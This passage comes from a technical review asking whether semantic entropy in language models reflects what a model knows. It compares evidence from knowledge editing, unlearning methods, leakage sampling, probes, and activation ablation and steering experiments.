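Checks on unrelated questions need to be sensitive enough to detect small changes. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 8B agreed with the reference answer on only about a third of the ZsRE questions meant to test whether other knowledge survives. They propose comparing the model's output distributions before and after the edit, which needs no reference answer. Semantic entropy on those questions could be compared the same way.

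Random changes to the weights are a useful control, but editing can do kinds of damage that random changes don't. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested this on facts the edits didn't change. He gave Qwen2.5 7B passages that contradicted or supported what it remembered, then measured how well its confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones.

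After 1,000 MEMIT edits, Anand's error measure worsened by 0.102, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 63% to 61%. Random changes severe enough to cut that score to 37% worsened the error measure by 0.088. The facts tested had no new version to conflict with the old one, so the result is evidence of damage specific to editing. So even if edits raise entropy more than random changes do, an experimenter can't conclude that conflict is the cause.

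Editing an invented subject is a better control, though this is a proposal, not a published experiment. The experimenter would use the same method to give the invented subject an answer and to edit a real subject, then compare their entropy. Since the invented subject has no old fact, any extra entropy for the real one would point to conflict between its old and new facts. The subjects would need careful matching, because Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues found in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* that edits may do more collateral harm when the subject has many relations or a robust representation in the model.

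Uncertainty can rise without damage to the weights. IKE adds text to the prompt and changes no weights, yet uncertainty rose by 16% to 79% when Gu and colleagues used it. On new wordings, it also left Llama 3.2 3B as underconfident as ROME did. Competition between the prompt and the stored fact could explain both results, but the added text might also change the answers for other reasons.

Damage more likely explains the decline in Reddy and Kuo's experiment, since the later edits concerned other objects and added no new evidence against the edited fact. For single edits, conflict probably accounts for some of the increase, but we can't tell how much from Gu and colleagues' totals.

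#### Edits that rest on shortcuts

Both explanations assume that the model has learned the new fact, but it may not have. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to give English as the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, then prompted them with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models often still produced "English", as if the edit had tied that word to her name regardless of the rest of the sentence.

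After editing with MEMIT, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer on 98.2% of ordinary prompts in one dataset, but also on 69.4% of negated prompts, where it was wrong. This failure was much less common on another dataset, where the figures were 77.5% and 6.2%. Edited models also did badly when asked whether the new statement was true. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT, gave the new answer on 93.4% of direct prompts in the first dataset but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly.

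Such a shortcut could reduce semantic entropy on the direct question to zero without giving the model a new belief. It could also raise entropy if it sometimes failed and the model gave the old answer, which would look like a conflict between two beliefs. To tell a shortcut from competing beliefs, an experimenter could ask the model to judge the old and new statements separately. Those judgements should also waver if the model has two competing beliefs, whereas a model with only a shortcut should keep endorsing the old fact. Negated prompts would help too, provided the experimenter tested them on unedited facts as well, since the original model might handle negation badly.

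Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to each model, so accumulated damage may have contributed to these failures. Repeating the checks after a single edit would show whether one edit is enough to produce the shortcut.

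## Does uncertainty rise when facts are unlearned?

Uncertainty often rises after unlearning, but this is weak evidence that semantic entropy tracks what a model knows, because many unlearning methods train the model to be uncertain. Other methods train it to give one fixed reply, which lowers entropy. The main experiments also measured the entropy of a choice among fixed options, the chance that the right answer appears in repeated samples, or the output of a probe, rather than semantic entropy.

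Unlike editing, unlearning removes an answer without replacing it. The model should then return to its answer prior, and its entropy should return to the level of the never-taught baseline.

### As uncertain as a model that never learned the fact

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, turn this expectation into a definition. For a subject X, a relation R and the possible answers Y, unlearning requires that

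H(Y | X, R; D) ≈ H(Y | X, R; D∖F)

H is entropy, D is the training data and F is the fact to remove. The left side is the entropy of the unlearned model's answers, and the right side is the entropy of answers from a model trained on the same data without the fact. In one of the paper's examples, X is Wilhelm Wattenbach, R is "born in" and the right answer is Rantzau.

Sun and colleagues contrast unlearning with obfuscation, which hides a fact among false ones. One such method, WHP+, trains a model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. They expect obfuscation to leave entropy too low, because it moves probability from the right answer to a few distractors instead of spreading it over everything the model might guess.

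Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. They had the model write 20 passages about each person and generated 300 to 400 questions from the passages. Extra questions about 100 celebrities kept the model's other answers close to the original ones. They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning ten people from Wikipedia two at a time. The entropies in the table use natural logarithms.

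| Model | Yes-no entropy (true answers) | Multiple-choice entropy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Multiple-choice entropy on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.18 | 74.3% | 0.20 |
| WHP+ | 0.43 | 1.10 | 36.7% | 0.55 |
| DF-MCQ | 0.65 | 1.61 | 18.9% | 0.66 |
| Highest possible | 0.69 | 1.61 | – | 1.61 |

DF-MCQ trains the model to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution P over C options and an even distribution. That divergence equals log C − H(P), so minimising it maximises entropy. The multiple-choice entropy of 1.61 is the maximum for five options (log 5), so it shows only that the training reached its target.

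The yes-no result is more informative because the training contained no yes-no questions. Sun and colleagues told the model it must answer yes or no, then asked questions such as whether Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. Without refusals, only two meanings are possible, so the entropy over yes and no should be close to semantic entropy. It rose from 0.09 to 0.65, as the uncertainty interpretation predicts. But the training may have taught the model to give uncertain answers whenever the person's name comes up, and that habit could carry over to new kinds of question even if the model still stores the fact.

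Some knowledge may have survived the unlearning. The DF-MCQ model answered "yes" for 78% of the true answers and for 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. But only 23 questions had true answers, so the gap is about three to five questions.

Sun and colleagues compared their models with the highest possible entropy, not with a model trained without the facts, so they didn't test their own definition. A model trained without the facts may have a lower entropy than the maximum because, as they acknowledge, a name may suggest a nationality. A model that had never read about Wattenbach might guess that he was German and give five towns probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% (invented figures). Its entropy would be 1.36, so by the definition a model with the maximum entropy for five towns, 1.61, would be too uncertain.

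Entropy also rose on related facts that the model was supposed to keep, such as where the village of Rantzau is, which come from the same Wikipedia pages as the target facts. DF-MCQ more than tripled entropy on these related facts and lowered accuracy from 77% to 63%. On the target facts, DF-MCQ raised entropy by 1.43 and WHP+ raised it by 0.92. Subtracting each method's rise on the related facts leaves 0.97 for DF-MCQ and 0.57 for WHP+.

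For one pair of people, WHP+ raised multiple-choice entropy from 0.18 to 0.92 while accuracy rose from 49% (19 of 39 answers) to 72% (28 of 39). Losing the right answers can't explain why the model became less certain about this pair. The sample is small, but it shows that an unlearning method can raise entropy without removing knowledge.

### Methods that set the entropy directly

DF-MCQ is one of several methods whose training objective includes entropy. The following table gives ten invented answers for each model to the question of where Wattenbach was born.

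| Model | Ten answers | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never taught | Berlin four times, Hamburg and Leipzig twice each, Vienna and Dresden once each | 2.12 |
| Trained to raise entropy | Ten different towns | 3.32 |
| Trained to suppress "Rantzau" | Berlin ten times | 0 |
| Trained to lower entropy | New York ten times | 0 |
| Trained to refuse | "I don't know" in ten different wordings | 0 |
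| Badly damaged | Ten different strings of nonsense | 3.32 |

All six models have stopped naming Rantzau, or never did, but the five unlearned ones all have the wrong entropy.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, propose raising entropy directly. They train the model to guess each next token in the forget set at random, as a randomly initialised network would. Such a network contains no trace of the forgotten fact, but it also lacks general knowledge, such as what a town is. If a model had never been taught the fact, its guesses would still reflect everything else it had learned.

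If this training fully succeeded, the model would produce random tokens. A judge would probably put each string of nonsense in its own group, so semantic entropy would be at its maximum for a reason unrelated to Wattenbach. Yuan and colleagues also use a measure they call token entropy. The term usually means uncertainty about the next token, but their measure shows how repetitive the words within one answer are, so a model that writes "work work work" scores low.

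A method called PALU applies entropy maximisation more narrowly. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) target only the first few tokens of the sensitive part of an answer, and only the most probable candidates for each of those tokens. The loss for one token is

(1/K) Σ (zᵢ − c)²

The sum runs over the K leading candidates, zᵢ is the logit of candidate i, and c is a fixed target. When every logit equals c, the K candidates are equally probable, so this method also raises entropy by construction.

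Zhai and colleagues explain why older unlearning methods may not raise entropy. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, which lowers the probability of the right answer, but the lost probability may all shift to one alternative. If "Rantzau" falls from 95% to 5% while "Berlin" rises from 5% to 95% (invented figures), the entropy is 0.29 bits both before and after.

Yuan and colleagues report a possible real case. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of gradient ascent. After unlearning, a model gave the name of an author born in Kuwait City as Fatima Al-Sabah instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They report only one answer, so we can't tell whether the model would repeat this name or give a different one each time.

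TOFU makes it easy to train a baseline model that was never taught the facts, and comparisons with that baseline suggest that maximising entropy can overshoot it. Zhai and colleagues report a score based on the probability a model assigns to false answers relative to the true one. With Llama 2 7B, the original model scored 0.51 and the never-taught model 0.67. PDU, an earlier method that maximises entropy over the whole vocabulary, scored 0.76, and PALU scored 0.70. With Llama 3.1 8B, the never-taught model scored 0.62 and the two methods 0.65 and 0.66.

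Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, do the opposite and minimise entropy. They found that an unlearned model may hide an answer when it always picks the most probable token but reveal it when it samples. To prevent this, they add a term to the training loss:

loss = unlearning loss + λ × (average token entropy on the forget set)

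A smaller term with the opposite sign keeps answers on other subjects varied. As λ increased, answers about forgotten authors varied less and less in how closely they matched the truth, until the variation almost disappeared. The temperature was also set to 0 whenever the model's average confidence exceeded a threshold. The model then gives the same answer on every run, so its semantic entropy is exactly zero. Anyone who took low semantic entropy as a sign of knowledge would conclude that the model had learned the forgotten facts thoroughly.

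### Refusals look like certainty

Many unlearning methods are designed to make the model refuse to answer. One common method replaces each answer in the forget set with a random choice from 100 phrases such as "I don't know." If the model learned to use all 100 equally often, the entropy over strings would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero, as it is for a model that names Rantzau on every run.

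Sun and colleagues' results show this problem. Their training data included no refusals, but they adjusted the learning rate until the model declined to write about the forgotten people, and it then refused 93% of open questions about them. Semantic entropy on those questions was probably close to zero, while entropy on multiple-choice questions about the same people was as high as possible. If we interpret entropy as uncertainty, the low value would mean that the model knew where Wattenbach was born, and the high value would mean that it didn't.

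Farquhar and colleagues set entropy to its maximum when most replies are refusals. This rule would remove this contradiction, but it would also assign maximum entropy to questions on which a model that was never taught the fact would still tend to guess the same answer, such as whether a tennis player is right-handed. It would be better to report the share of refusals separately and calculate semantic entropy from the remaining answers. Another option is to forbid refusals, as Sun and colleagues did for the yes-no questions, though this may change the answers in other ways.

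Sun and colleagues treat refusal as a sign of successful unlearning because they assume that a well-trained model declines to answer when it doesn't know. But on TOFU, the never-taught baseline is a model fine-tuned on the other invented authors, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers about the missing ones to be hallucinations. Fine-tuning on so many definite answers probably encouraged it to guess, much as training on biographies made a small model overconfident about unfamiliar people.

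Yuan and colleagues see these hallucinations as a reason not to imitate the baseline, since made-up claims about a real person could do harm. That is sensible for a product, but a test of the uncertainty interpretation needs these guesses because they show how widely this model's answers spread when it lacks the fact. A model trained to refuse no longer shows that spread, even if it has also lost the fact.

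### Forgotten answers that come back

Entropy may also stay low after unlearning because the fact is still there. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, looked for surviving facts by asking the same question many times. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. On TOFU, an answer scores 1 if it implies the supposedly forgotten one and 0 if it doesn't. If each sample reveals the answer to a question with probability p, then for that question

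leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

They drew 200 answers from Llama 3.2 1B at temperature 1 for each of 400 questions about 20 authors. The table gives the average leak@k.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with Scholten and colleagues' entropy term | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| Never taught | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
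| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. NPO's 74.5% supports this less than it seems to. The never-taught model reached 62.2% without having seen the answers, so a large part of the leakage must come from guessing. Leak@k turns a small chance into a large one, because an answer that appears in 1% of samples has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples.

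Guessing may also explain one of their examples from a set of news questions. When asked which bus route replaced route 666 to Hel in Poland, even the model trained without the relevant articles correctly answered 669 at least once in 64 samples.

The gap between the original and never-taught models gives a fairer measure of what NPO removed. NPO closed 69% of that gap when measured with one sample and 53% with 128. Some knowledge therefore survived, and it shows up more clearly in rare answers. Semantic entropy is usually computed from ten samples, which would mostly miss this knowledge. An answer with a 1% chance appears in fewer than one in ten sets of that size, and its term in the entropy formula is only 0.07 bits.

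Averages can also hide which facts a model has lost. After unlearning with NPO, the model's share of right answers was almost the same when it always chose the most probable token (19.0%) as when it sampled (20.5%). But when it sampled, it gave the right answer 10.7% of the time on questions it had got wrong by choosing the most probable token, and 62.4% of the time on those it had got right. The manipulation check therefore has to test each fact separately, because pooling the questions would mix facts the model has mostly lost with facts it still gives more often than not.

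Adding the entropy term to NPO slightly increased leakage at every number of samples. Lowering entropy concentrates probability on whichever answer is already most likely, and for some questions that may have been the correct one. Scholten and colleagues reported less leakage with their term, but they used a different model, measured leakage by word overlap with the true answer, and also adjusted the temperature.

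RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, has the opposite problem. It repeatedly samples answers from the model, picks out those that reveal the fact, and trains the model against them. The resulting model revealed the answer within 128 samples only 4.1% of the time. A model that simply didn't know the fact would guess right far more often, so RULE seems to have taught the model to avoid these answers. That is good for privacy but makes RULE unsuitable for testing how ignorance affects entropy.

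Reisizadeh and colleagues also traced how a model leaked a fact it was supposed to have forgotten, that a practical driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. Averaged over only two leaked answers, the probability of the digit 4 after a pound sign was just 18%, but the probabilities of later digits rose as high as 86%. These figures suggest that most of the uncertainty was in the first digit, so the average token entropy over a whole answer could be low even when the answers differ greatly in meaning.

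### Probes trained on a partly unlearned model

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, provide some evidence that removing knowledge affects a model's internal uncertainty. Their aim was practical. They wanted probes that predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. Such a probe has to learn from cases in which the model is unsure, but strong models answer nearly all easy questions correctly. Hager and colleagues therefore made the models less sure on purpose:

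1. Run gradient ascent on 11,679 easy science questions from a set called SciQ, for 600 to 1,000 steps.
2. Train a probe on the altered model's hidden states for 1,000 other easy questions, half of them about science and half about common sense.
3. Apply the probe, without further training, to the original model on two sets of hard science questions, GPQA and part of MMLU-Pro.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the unaltered model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B, and took the hidden states either just after the question or after the answer. With two test sets, this gave 12 comparisons.

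Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. A probe that gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right scores 0.81 on that question. They also calculated the AUROC of the probe's confidence.

They also tried two other sources of uncertainty. One was dropout, which randomly switches off some signals in the model's attention layers. The other was a set of questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous.

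| Source of uncertainty | Better Brier score than the ordinary probe | Better AUROC than the ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Dropout | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Ambiguous questions | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Gradient ascent made the probes much less overconfident. For Llama on GPQA, with hidden states taken after the answer, it improved the Brier score from 0.494 to 0.320. The probe had learned what Llama's hidden states look like when it fails easy science questions because its knowledge is damaged, and this made the probe less confident on questions the original Llama couldn't answer. This is some evidence that the model's hidden states are similar whether knowledge was removed or never learned.

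The evidence is weaker than the Brier scores suggest, however, because a probe can improve its score just by being less confident about everything. Llama answered only 24.7% of the GPQA questions correctly, and a probe that always predicted 24.7% would have a Brier score of 0.186, better than any of the trained probes. Gradient ascent also reduced the AUROC in this comparison from 0.685 to 0.532, so the probe became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hager and colleagues liken the effect to adjusting a model's confidence after training.

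The dropout result casts more doubt on the link with knowledge. Dropout removes no particular fact, yet it improved the Brier score in more comparisons than gradient ascent did. With dropout, Llama's Brier score in the same setting was 0.227. Both methods may have taught the probes to recognise a disturbed model, whatever the cause. The weaker results with ambiguous questions suggest that some kinds of uncertainty work better than others, but the differences are small, and ambiguous questions did slightly better than gradient ascent on AUROC.

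We also don't know which facts the models lost. Hager and colleagues looked for small changes that would increase uncertainty, and say they were not trying to erase knowledge completely. They chose gradient ascent partly because it worked best in a preliminary trial on a smaller Llama model. In that trial, gradient ascent cut the calibration error from 0.230 to 0.077, whereas NPO increased it to 0.266. We therefore can't conclude from the main results that unlearning in general increases internal uncertainty.

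They did not measure semantic entropy either. Each probe estimates the chance that one multiple-choice answer is right, and a model's hidden states could contain a sign of doubt even if it gave the same answer on all ten runs. A follow-up experiment could unlearn a random half of the SciQ questions and draw ten free-form answers to every question before and after. If semantic entropy rose only on the unlearned half, missing knowledge would be a good explanation. If it rose equally on both halves, gradient ascent would probably have disturbed the model in general, as dropout does.

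## What do activation ablations and steering show?

Switching off a few dozen neurons in a language model's last layer can make its predictions less spread out without teaching it anything. Experimenters can also block the model's recall of a fact while it runs, which tests the uncertainty interpretation more directly. But the main published attempts measured token entropy, refusals or the single most probable answer, so they don't show how semantic entropy responds.

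Ablation and steering change a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, but not its weights. Ablation switches off chosen neurons, attention heads or directions, or holds them at their average values. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states. Blocking recall of a fact counts as a knowledge intervention, although the model can recall the fact again as soon as the ablation ends. Changing only the output's confidence is a control, because it shows how much entropy can change while knowledge stays fixed.

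### Blocking the recall of a fact

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) traced how the Gemma 2 models recall a fact about a named subject. Attention heads copy information between tokens. Early heads gather the subject's name into its last token, and later heads extract the requested attribute from that token and move it to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. An experimenter could interrupt this process at any stage.

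Ablating a single neuron is unlikely to remove a fact from the model. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) cites earlier work that found several neurons redundantly carrying the same fact. If the fact survived the ablation and semantic entropy stayed the same, that wouldn't count against the uncertainty interpretation, because the model would still know the answer.

A broader method is to smooth a model's attention, so that its heads draw more evenly on the tokens. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that smoothing the early layers raised both loss and token entropy much more sharply on tokens that state facts than on function tokens, which hold a sentence together grammatically. The right facts became less probable and the predictions more spread out, as we would expect if the uncertainty interpretation were correct.

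However, the comparison with function tokens is a weak control. Grammar often leaves only one or two plausible function words, so almost any disturbance might affect the factual tokens more. Smoothing also disrupts the recall of facts in general. It would be better to compare facts the model knew with facts it didn't, since blocking recall should raise entropy only on the facts it knew.

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) blocked the model's access to answers in the prompt rather than answers in the weights. They ablated induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copy what came after it. They used questions from CoQA, which asks about supplied passages, and kept the correctly answered ones on which these heads were most active. Replacing the outputs of the top five induction heads with their averages raised loss and token entropy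 more than doing the same to five random heads.

When these models lost the route to an answer, they therefore became less certain on average, rather than confidently wrong. Kossen and colleagues found the complementary result that semantic entropy fell when they added passages to the prompt, but neither experiment changed a fact stored in the weights.

Experimenters could also supply a fact this way. Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied activations from prompts about known subjects into prompts about unknown ones and measured how much of the difference in logits this recovered. A proposed test would sample ten answers before and after the patch to see whether giving the model a definite attribute to extract also lowers semantic entropy, though the patch might also carry over a general sign of familiarity.

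### Features that mark a name as familiar

Models seem to represent whether they recognise a name separately from what they know about the person or thing it refers to. Ferrando and colleagues found this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

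They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding a feature's direction d to the hidden state x:

x_new = x + αd

α sets the steering strength. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, adding the unknown-entity feature produced refusals almost every time. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and editing the weights so that the model couldn't write in the unknown-entity direction reduced them a lot. When asked about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, the unsteered model refused, but the model steered with the known-entity feature made up an answer.

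The unknown-entity feature also affected recall. Adding it made the heads that extract attributes attend less to the subject's name, even when the model knew the subject, while adding the known-entity feature made them attend more. Steering with these features therefore partly changes the model's knowledge and partly changes how readily it answers.

Semantic entropy is hard to interpret here because consistent refusals score zero, just as consistent correct answers do. If steering turned ten refusals about Wilson Brown into ten different invented birthplaces, entropy would rise from zero to its maximum, even though steering had added a signal that the name was familiar. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals, so their results don't show whether the invented details would differ between runs.

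A cleaner experiment, not yet published, would use the base model, where these features were first found and which has no special training to refuse. Adding the unknown-entity feature during a question about Michael Jordan should make the model's answers more varied and closer to the answer prior, which one could estimate by asking about obscure players. Adding the known-entity feature during a question about Wilson Brown gives the model no facts about him, so if semantic entropy still fell, a false sign of familiarity would be enough to lower it.

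#### Refusing without forgetting

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that steering a model towards refusal may change little more than its first few words. In Qwen3 1.7B, moderate steering made most wrong answers begin like a refusal, typically with "As", but only about a third of them ended as refusals. The rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its hidden states, also led to refusals about a third of the time.

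The opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the originally correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction "gates the opening speech act rather than the knowledge behind it". Since the correct answers survived, the push did not remove the facts behind them. These experiments don't measure the spread of the model's answers, because the model always chose its most probable token.

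The strength of the push also matters. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the responses that opened as refusals also ended as refusals when the push was larger than the hidden state, compared with 30% to 40% when it was smaller. Ferrando and colleagues steered a model of the same type with a push about twice as long as its hidden states. They used a different direction and different questions, but the size of the push may explain some of their near-total refusal rate.

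Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, also treat the decision to answer as separate from knowledge. They measured it with a margin, computed before the model writes anything:

Δ = (highest logit of any token that begins an answer) − (highest logit of any token that begins a refusal)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Across ten models, the margin was positive on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, although it was usually lower on those than on answerable ones. The margin was traced to a small group of attention heads and other sublayers, which made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

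Making the components that promote answering ten times stronger almost eliminated refusals to answerable questions, but making those that promote refusal even a thousand times stronger hardly reduced unwarranted answers. Any change in the share of refusals would change semantic entropy, so an experimenter who ablates a supposed store of facts should check that the margin hasn't changed.

### Neurons that set the spread of the output

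Entropy neurons come closer to changing confidence alone. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these neurons flatten a model's predictions while barely affecting which token ranks first:

1. A neuron in the last layer adds a vector to the hidden state.
2. The vector points almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix, which turns the hidden state into one logit per token, nearly ignores. On its own, the vector therefore favours no token.
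3. The vector does make the hidden state longer. The final normalisation step, LayerNorm, rescales the hidden state to a standard size, which shrinks everything else in it.
4. All the logits shrink in proportion, so the probabilities become more even but the tokens keep their order.

For example, suppose the part of the hidden state that determines the logits has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 20, so normalisation halves the effect of the original part. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities change from 67%, 24% and 9% to about 51%, 31% and 19%, and the entropy rises from 1.20 bits to 1.47.

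Stolfo and colleagues checked this account by fixing neurons at their average activation, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, it made a substantial difference and in some cases removed most of the effect on the loss. They found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

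Kuleshova and colleagues fixed the top 30 entropy neurons in the last layer at their average values while models answered questions from CoQA. Token entropy fell in all three models they tested. Doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. Fixing neurons in the last layer can't teach a model anything, so token entropy must depend on something besides what the model knows.

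#### The consequences for semantic entropy

Ablating entropy neurons should affect semantic entropy much as lowering the temperature would. The model that has never heard of a tennis player says "right-handed" 90% of the time. If an ablation doubled its logits, the odds would rise from 9:1 to 81:1 and the entropy would fall from 0.47 bits to about 0.1, though the model would know no more about the player. A model that assigns equal probability to eight offices would still have an entropy of 3 bits, because equal logits stay equal when multiplied by the same number.

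Temperature affects semantic entropy, but this alone isn't a serious objection to the uncertainty interpretation because researchers use the same temperature for every question. Entropy neurons are harder to control for because their activity varies with the input, much like a temperature setting that changes from one question to the next. Two questions could have different semantic entropies partly because of these neurons, even if the model knew equally much about both.

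Kuleshova and colleagues found that induction heads lower entropy by helping a model copy the right answer, but also appear to activate entropy neurons, which raise it. A model may therefore look uncertain about an answer it has correctly copied from a passage. In their tests on long answers based on supplied documents, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.60 for Mistral 7B and 0.53 for Llama 2 7B. They didn't show that entropy neurons caused these low scores, and long answers are difficult for semantic entropy anyway.

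Entropy neurons might also be part of how missing knowledge raises entropy. Stolfo and colleagues believe these neurons help calibrate a model's confidence, in which case ignorance could activate them. To test this, an experimenter could teach a model a fact and measure how much semantic entropy falls, once with the entropy neurons working normally and once with them fixed at their average values. If it fell much less with the neurons fixed, knowledge would be affecting semantic entropy partly through them, and it would be a mistake to treat them purely as a control.

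#### A less clean control than it seems

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that ablating entropy neurons can also change which source a model's answer comes from. They gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could complete the sentence with its stored answer (France), the answer in the prompt (Italy) or something else. The table shows the effect on Phi-1.5's answers of fixing 12 entropy neurons at their average values, compared with doing the same to 100 random sets of 12 neurons.

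| Change in the answer | Entropy neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| From something else to the prompt's answer | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| From the stored answer to the prompt's answer | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| From the prompt's answer to the stored answer | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. The effect is small, since at least 96% of the answers in each group kept the same source. The entropy neurons had a greater overall effect than about 99% of the random sets in three models, but only about 91% in Mistral 7B and 92.5% in Pythia 1.4B.

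The result still matters when these neurons are used as a control. The models always chose the most probable token, and scaling all the logits together can't change which one is largest. Some of the ablated neurons must therefore have directly raised some tokens' logits relative to others. An experimenter should check that the ablation leaves the ranking of answers unchanged on each question, and avoid prompts that contain possible answers.

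### A direction for expressed doubt

Models can also express doubt in words, and this verbal doubt has its own direction in their hidden states. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had a larger model rate how much doubt each answer expressed. They averaged a model's hidden states over questions with hesitant answers and subtracted the average over questions with assertive answers. Adding the resulting direction made three models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less.

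They also calculated semantic entropy from ten samples per question. The table gives its correlation with expressed doubt before any steering.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (search queries) | PopQA (facts about named subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Refusals explain part of the mismatch. When asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, a model refused to answer on all ten runs. These refusals expressed maximum doubt, but their semantic entropy was 0. On PopQA, 31% of questions got only refusals, compared with 1.4% on TriviaQA. Ji and colleagues call the zero an artefact of using semantic entropy as a stand-in for uncertainty, because the model "knows that it does not know".

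Models also gave many assertive wrong answers with high semantic entropy, which Ji and colleagues wanted them to hedge. For questions they flagged as likely to produce hallucinations, they steered the model towards doubt by the gap between its semantic entropy and its expressed doubt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On NQ-Open, this raised the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.38 to 0.69.

That improvement doesn't show that steering changed semantic entropy. Semantic entropy determined how strongly the model was steered, so the method would bring the two measures closer together even if it changed only the wording of the answers. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 47.7%, which suggests that most of the model's knowledge remained available, but refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.6%.

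Steering a model to express doubt could therefore lower semantic entropy by turning varied guesses into refusals, even though the model's knowledge wouldn't have changed. If steering only put "maybe" before each guess, a good judge would group the answers as before and the entropy would stay the same. This makes steering for expressed doubt a useful control, as long as the experimenter reports refusals separately.

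### When higher entropy means damage

An ablation can raise entropy just by giving a model's later layers activations unlike any they normally receive. If a neuron's activation is always close to 5, for example, setting it to zero is a large change, so many researchers set it to its average instead. But setting several neurons to their averages can also create a combination that never occurs in normal use. For example, two neurons that always take opposite values, either +1 and −1 or −1 and +1, would both be set to their average of zero.

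Steering can also flatten a model's predictions by making a hidden state too long. Adding a vector twice as long as the hidden state, at right angles to it, makes the total 2.24 times as long as the original. If nothing in the later layers corrected for this, the final normalisation would shrink the original content to 45% of its usual size. The predictions could then flatten for the same reason as when entropy neurons are active, even if the added vector meant nothing.

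Random vectors of the same length are therefore an essential control for steering. Ferrando and colleagues included them when they measured attention, and used random features at the same strength when they counted refusals. The need for them is clear from the study of expressed doubt, where Ji and colleagues found that random vectors also reduced the rate of confident hallucinations in Llama 3.1 8B:

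| Questions | No steering | Random vector | Doubt direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three quarters of the improvement. The doubt direction had a clear effect of its own on the other two datasets, but without the random-vector control, an experimenter would have overestimated its effect on all three.

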